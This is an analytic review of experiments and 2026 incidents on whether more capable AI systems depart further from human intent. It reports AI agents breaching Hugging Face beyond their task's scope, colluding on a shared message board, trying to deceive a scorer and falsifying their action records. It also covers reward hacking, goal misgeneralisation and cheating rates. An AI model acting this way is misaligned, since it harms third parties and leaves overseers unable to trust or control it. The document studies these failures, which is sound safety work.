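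A monitoring system examined all 1,601 attempts in the main experiments and identified cheating by the agents in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

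The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, while a version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog said automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The limit is important because of an argument that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had made in May in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

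Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers, while others need judgement. Some judgements are easy to check, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard, and people get them wrong in consistent ways. Alignment research includes many hard judgements. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they test for honesty in less dangerous settings and then have to judge what the results imply.

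Bowkis and colleagues expect people to have more trouble spotting mistakes in AI research than in human research. If reviewers' approval shapes how a system learns, training will remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. A check that catches nine errors in ten at first could therefore catch a smaller share later, even if the reviewers are just as careful. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent running an experiment on deception might choose a file name that reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

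Sound studies can still mislead people if they share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims, and that each of ten tests would miss such a system half the time. If the system passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it has hidden aims drops to about 1 in 9,000. If all ten tests depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is still about 1 in 19. Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse when copies of one AI system do most of the research, because the copies share the same training.

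There may also be too much research for people to check. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could cover about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Most of the output would be routine, and other AI systems could summarise it, but people would then have to trust the summaries.

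Clear scores already give capability research an advantage over alignment research. Lermen argues that a model cannot fake a high score on a hard maths test with known answers but might be able to fake honesty. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only 30 minutes to train, but some failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, and testing a remedy for those would take much longer. Alignment research could therefore fall behind capability research even while it improves.

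Chen and colleagues and Bowkis and colleagues agree on more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had explained the danger of automating work that people can't judge. They disagree mainly about how far success on measurable problems will extend to problems that people can't judge. The results on unseen tests are encouraging, but those tests measured the same ten behaviours. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on completed research projects whose results they haven't seen, so that people can compare the agents' conclusions with the known answers. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

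## Experiments that vary capability and measure departures from intent

A researcher can test whether greater capability makes an AI system depart further from what people want by making the system more capable, keeping its objective the same and measuring how its behavior changes. Few experiments do exactly this. Some change the objective or the training data, and others raise capability through further training, which may also change the system's goals. Results that seem to conflict often come from experiments that changed different things.

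### Larger agents and a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, came close to the ideal test. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and diabetes treatment. For each, they chose a true reward to represent what people want, then wrote flawed versions of it, nine in all across the four simulations. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones.

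In one task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. People want short journeys, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged smoothly and slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and the agent controls two more waiting to join. If the two merge, all 22 cars travel at 90 km/h. If they stay on the slip road, the other 20 travel at 100 km/h and the average across all 22 rises to about 91 km/h, even though two cars never arrive.

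Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a size where the agent switched to a different strategy, and the behavior of smaller agents gave little sign of the change. A developer could therefore see steady improvement across a series of systems and then a sharp drop in the next one.

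Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the researchers also gave agents finer control, better information or longer training. Cars that could adjust their acceleration more precisely scored about the same on the flawed reward but lower on the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training on one flawed reward raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Larger networks did not cause this harm in the other four cases. One flawed reward in the Atari game favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them collect the reward without flying.

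People can also disagree about whether a system has failed. In the epidemic simulation, one flawed reward left out the political backlash against restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble, and kept both illness and restrictions low on average. Under the true reward, this policy counted as a failure because the public might not accept early restrictions, but many people would prefer it to the smaller agents' policy.

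The experiment shows that increasing capability while holding the reward fixed can turn a tolerable flaw into a serious one. Because the researchers designed the flaws, five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Developers of language models usually optimise them against a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far this optimisation can go before the results get worse, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

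Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself to earn higher proxy scores.

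They measured optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the optimised model's answers from the original model's. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R fits these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so we can calculate the whole curve. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration. The original model scores 0.

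| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, and choosing from about 24 million would erase the entire gain. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would see nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held up when they tested it at n = 60,000.

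In this experiment, increasing the reward model's capability had different effects from increasing the language model's. A larger reward model made β smaller, so the true score peaked higher and later. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two language models' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same for both.

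This result is more reassuring than the traffic result. One likely reason is that the larger language model did not search any harder for flaws in the reward, whereas the larger traffic agents found a strategy that the smaller ones had missed. The comparison also covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. And because a reward model replaced the human judges, the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they actually want.

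Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias also accounted for the amount of human judgement. The largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

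They tested the formula on proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because it contains a logarithm, doubling the gain when data are the limit means raising the number of comparisons, M, to its fourth power, ignoring constants, for example from 100 to 100 million. Optimising further without more data risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

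This could become a problem if the cost of optimisation falls much faster than the cost of human judgement. But the theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers will matter. In practice, developers can collect new judgements on the answers a model has started to give. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model in k rounds would add βd log k to the final score under reinforcement learning, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

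### Agents that kept their skills and pursued something else

A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations, mostly in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

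The same thing happened in other games. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

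Observers can also easily misidentify the goal such an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right, although further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the second explanation. The agent may not have been completely indifferent to coins, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

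An agent must be capable to show this kind of failure. If it fell into the first pit of every unfamiliar level, it would not appear to be pursuing anything. Varied training levels gave the CoinRun agents skills that worked in new places, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so training did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right, still showed the problem.

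Langosco and colleagues found that agents followed the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduces the failure and reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* proposes a different remedy, an agent that keeps learning in the new levels without being told what earns a reward there.

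These remedies take little effort once somebody knows which two goals training failed to distinguish. Those goals are obvious when they are reaching a coin and reaching a wall, but developers of a general-purpose assistant would first have to think of the unintended goal it might learn. The experiments also varied the training levels while holding capability roughly constant, so they show that a skilled agent can pursue an unintended goal, but not that its goals diverge further from human intent as its skills improve.

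### Consistent errors and random errors

An AI system that does something unintended may do the same wrong thing every time or a different wrong thing on each attempt. Only consistent errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts to test co-author Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

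The split between bias and variance comes from statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two models each answer it twice.

| | Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
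|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12 and 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Large model | 10 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. The large model has less of both consistent and random error, but its error-incoherence is higher because its consistent error has shrunk more.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs. In most tests, each model attempted each problem at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response on nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

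Harder questions might simply lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They found higher error-incoherence in the longer half, even though accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

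Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself is not the cause. An unusually long attempt may instead be a symptom of the model losing track of the task.

The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors of all kinds, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as networks learning the right target sooner than they learn to keep heading for it.

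*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay by RobertM, argues that the results on size lean the other way. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the measure, because a model that made almost no errors would count as almost completely incoherent if the few it made were random, even though it could be very capable. RobertM adds that a small network that always misses its target in the same direction because it lacks the ability to hit it is not misaligned in the usual sense.

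In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team also revised Anthropic's blog post about the paper. But a longer reply defended the main conclusion. If most of a model's error is random, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across runs. If a system secretly schemed towards a particular outcome, its errors would show up as bias.

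That last point holds only if the tests give a scheming system a reason to act. Most of these tests have right answers, and a system with a hidden goal could still answer a chemistry question correctly. Although the experiment is good evidence about how models fail at hard tasks, it provides little evidence about what they would do if given an opportunity to pursue another goal.

Random failures may also be easier to reduce. Averaging the answers of several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers from the large model in the table would reduce its variance from 1 to 0.1 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 9%. However, this doesn't work for actions that an agent can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

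Hägele and colleagues divide bias into error from failing to learn the training objective and error in the objective itself. Their tasks had good objectives, so they saw almost no error of the latter kind. They expect variance and the failure to learn the objective to shrink towards zero as capability grows. Any error in the objective would remain, and a highly capable system would make that error consistently. On this account, a flawed reward would still produce failures like those of the traffic agents.

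### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found what appears to be the opposite pattern, with larger models more coherent. They compiled descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel any bias toward the first.

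From these choices they fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model chooses outcome x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability is 84%. The better these predictions match the model's choices, the more its preferences resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

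The match improved as models became more capable. Results also improved on a simpler test for circular preferences among three outcomes. Choosing at random would produce a circle in 25% of cases, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

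A perfectly aligned model would also have consistent preferences, so none of this is divergence from human intent. Divergence depends on what the models prefer, and those trends were mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, larger models more strongly disliked the more drastic reversals. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this pattern for capable agents, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show any model actually resisting a change. Larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is what people would want. Their liking for non-coercive power was moderate and did not change with size.

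GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These rates come from curves fitted to many choices, and the model may deny such views when asked directly.

How far these preferences can be trusted depends on whether they persist outside the questionnaire. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not say that they had no opinion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) challenges the idea that a model has a single stable set of preferences, arguing that deployment context reshapes them. It also points out that Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random noise. *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) tests the preferences by varying the parameters of the choices. This is useful because a model could rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still reverse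 its preferences when a number or a detail changed.

The 23 models differ in developer, data and later training as well as in capability, which weakens the comparison with model size. More capable models may also understand the questions better, which would make their answers more consistent even if nothing else about them had changed.

The two studies of coherence conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues pool many short answers to find a stable preference ranking, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model could consistently prefer working software to broken software and still ruin a long project in a different way on each attempt. If capable models are like this, long tasks will fail unpredictably for now, and a bad preference would become more dangerous as models became more reliable.

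### Reasoning training that weakens safety

In several experiments, researchers raised models' capability by training them to reason, then checked whether the models still behaved safely. The training problems were harmless, so any loss of safety was a side effect. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models can become less safe after such training and can reason their way out of the caution they had learned.

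*Safety Tax* (2025) reports a similar loss in models built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Further training on one set of safety examples reduced the models' score for harmful answers by 59.6%, and training on another reduced it by 29.1%. But the models then did worse on reasoning tests, so with this sequence of training, at least, developers had to trade some reasoning ability for safety.

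*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026) studies Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The main training set contained 10,000 reasoning examples and no harmful instructions. A keyword search flagged only 146 of the examples, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in a scientific context. The misalignment therefore can't come from bad examples in the data.

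The effect might still come from something other than better reasoning. These models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and almost any further training can weaken earlier learned behavior if nobody reinforces it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare reasoning training with equally long training that teaches no reasoning. The August paper compares its data with ordinary step-by-step mathematics solutions, but notes that the two sets differ in several ways, including how they mark off the reasoning.

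The cause matters little to users, who get a more capable but less safe model either way, but it matters a lot for forecasts. If better reasoning itself undermines safety, each advance will make the problem worse. If further training has only weakened the safe behavior a model had learned, developers can restore it after each advance, though *Safety Tax* suggests that doing so reduces the model's reasoning ability.

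### How far good and bad lessons spread

Training can also make a system misbehave in situations it never covered. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural emergent misalignment* that a model which had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards also misbehaved more broadly. One remedy they tested, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training to present the cheating as permitted in that setting, which gives the model less reason to generalise from it.

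The result connects the two kinds of failure in the earlier experiments. A flawed reward can teach a system a trick, as in the traffic simulation, and learning the trick can then lead to broader behaviour that resembles a misgeneralised goal. Capability matters indirectly, because a system must be capable enough to find the trick before it can learn from it. But the experiment varied what the model learned rather than its capability, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would generalise further from the same training.

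OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining tested whether training on documents causes the same kind of spread, and found that the effects of aligned and misaligned documents faded in less familiar tests. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, one on the same number about systems that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. They ended up about equally capable, so differences in ability could not explain differences in behaviour.

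On a test of sustained concern for human welfare, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Both scored higher than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may have made alignment more salient to the models, but admits that it has no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes worked better.

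As the reasoning training went on, alignment scores improved on every chat test except one, which measured willingness to blackmail someone. On the multiple-choice questions, scores stayed level or fell slightly for two of the three versions, and the tests of models acting as agents showed no clear pattern. These results were the most relevant to capability, though they were almost incidental to the study.

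Reasoning training appeared to make OpenAI's models better behaved in conversation but made the Qwen models less safe. This may be largely because the Qwen models had already had safety training, whose effects they could lose, and OpenAI's had not. The tests also measured different things. A model that understands a situation better may give more considerate advice and still be easier to talk into answering a dangerous question.

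### Capability, or the training that produced it

The table groups the experiments by what the researchers changed.

| What changed | Experiment | What happened to the departure from intent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, with a flawed reward | Pan and colleagues | It grew for five of nine rewards. |
| Optimisation pressure, with an imperfect reward model | Gao and colleagues | It shrank at first, then grew. |
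| Size of the language model, with an imperfect reward model | Gao and colleagues | It stayed about the same at a given KL divergence. |
| Size of the language model, on tasks with right answers | Hägele and colleagues | Total error shrank. The random share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on hard ones. |
| Many things at once, including size | Mazeika and colleagues | Larger models were more averse to coercion and to changes in their own preferences. |
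| Variety of training levels | Langosco and colleagues | It shrank as the coin's position varied more. |
| Further training in reasoning | *Safety Tax* | It grew, and safety training reduced it at a cost. |
| Further training in reasoning, without earlier safety training | OpenAI | It shrank on most chat tests. |

When researchers raised capability and kept the objective fixed, the result depended largely on the quality of the objective. More capable models came closer to what people wanted when they had correct answers to aim for, but more capable agents often moved further away when the reward was flawed. Gao and colleagues' language model is a partial exception, probably because they compared both model sizes at the same amount of optimisation.

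The experiments on reasoning are harder to interpret because the training that raised capability could also have changed the models' habits directly. Developers of real systems can't separate these effects either, because they also raise capability through training, and nobody has a way to make a model more capable without changing anything else about it. An experiment that isolates capability therefore answers a simpler question than the one developers face.

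A more informative test would train a series of language models of increasing size on the same flawed reward, with long tasks and many attempts at each. If the larger models exploited the flaw more often, and in the same way each time, that would confirm Pan and colleagues' result and the prediction that errors in the objective come to dominate. If their failures varied from attempt to attempt instead, that would give more reason to expect accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

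## What has been seen in frontier systems in 2025 and 2026

A company's successive models differ in more than capability, so a change in behavior from one to the next may have other causes. Observing them still shows what they do when they have real opportunities to depart from human intent. A later model might do so more often or more seriously. It might also do so as often as before but cause more damage because it is more capable.

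### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions allowed only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

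The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some agents had enough budget to keep working for days. On 8 July, a few of these agents, stuck on impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave one another messages through a shared internal service.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR investigating what followed. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11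 and 13 July, the agents obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, although those 198 made up only 22% of all tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

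Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so any of them could have earned full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how the check worked.

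Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they found the two motives often hard to separate.

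Early accounts put more emphasis on stolen answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. A student who wants a better mark might steal the answers to an exam, but breaking into the examiner's office to read the marking instructions would help in every exam that examiner marks. The agents on the board were looking for a general method of this second kind.

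### A proxy, and something besides

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, and used the score as a proxy. The agents pursued the score as they imagined it. Their chains of thought show that they knew this was not what OpenAI wanted, since they often described the attack as outside the scope of the task. One agent acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

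OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. The cheating therefore seems to come at least partly from a misspecified objective, as it did when researchers taught models to exploit rewards in controlled training.

The cooperation between agents is harder to explain this way. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. Others urged one agent to end its run early, while it still had a very large budget, so that they could learn about the scorer. It concluded that its own chances might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. An agent that cared only about its own score would have tried to benefit from other agents' work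 without taking such risks, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents doing this.

OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to settings without the tool. If so, the behaviour resembles a misgeneralised goal. But this explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels.

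The incident fits some predictions of instrumental convergence better than others. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 expressed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for many purposes. But the agents that gave up their own runs did not protect their survival at all costs. Bostrom's argument could still hold if their goal was the group's success, since an agent can serve that goal by ending its own run.

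Agents also observed a few limits. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board to approve it. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Another agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it continued to use stolen credentials. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

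At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them in tests. Their stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but the altered records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

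None of this establishes that the agents had goals that would outlast their tasks, and some evidence suggests they did not. The agent that coordinated much of the early work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. After others reported finding no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Nobody knows what they would have done with the access after earning a passing score.

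The project outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. A series of agents with short-lived goals can therefore have a lasting effect if each leaves something for the next to use.

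The evidence about motives also comes largely through another AI system. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were describing. Wijk and colleagues did not see them lie about a transcript, but were not confident that they would have noticed if one had.

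### Persistence rather than size

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when OpenAI first disclosed its role, it attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "even more capable". That description suggests that the trouble came with an increase in general ability. OpenAI's later technical report describes the second model more specifically, as an internal research prototype of about the same size as Sol that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and Sol for about 5%.

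OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched, so those shares are not rates of misbehaviour. They are still compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training for success on hard tasks makes a system persistent. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from persistence, but on an impossible task a persistent agent will keep searching after it has run out of legitimate options.

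Two further findings by OpenAI support this reading. Agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning effort available, and attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. This is the clearest sign in the incident that departures became more serious without becoming more frequent. It does not show that capability was the cause, because the training also rewarded some of the behaviour directly.

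OpenAI ran ExploitGym with only brief general instructions and without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. After the incident, it built a test of how often models try to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that its customers use. The setting can therefore affect behavior far more than the differences between model generations that researchers have measured so far.

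OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once. But agents had been leaving such messages during training since May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents later caused an outage, OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations, then resumed them on 7 July. It did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

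### Cheating rates across models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat, and another AI model reviewed each run. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as achieving a task's goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models cheated some of the time, and The Decoder reports their rates.

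| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training strongly influence cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the other two OpenAI models had a similar number of runs, chance alone could explain the differences among the three.

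The rates are lower bounds, because the reviewing model could miss cheating. When AISI questioned the tested models afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either.

AISI also points out that the consequences could grow while the rate stays the same. Suppose one model cheats in 12% of its runs and does real damage in one in every thousand of those. A more capable successor cheats in only 6% of its runs but does real damage in one in every hundred of those. The successor would cause damage five times as often, even though it cheats half as often. If people then used it for ten times as many tasks, there would be 50 times as many damaging runs.

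Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. A model that solves 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 has a success rate of 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and about 63% if the evaluator excludes those 20 tasks. METR faced this choice in June when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It scored the cheating in three ways and did not regard the resulting figures as robust. When a model cheats often, the capability figure in any comparison is therefore uncertain as well.

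### Sol and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and claimed that it was also better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports this with a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from the company's internal use of its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. In other tests, Astra was less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, circumvent controls or be misdirected by malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents.

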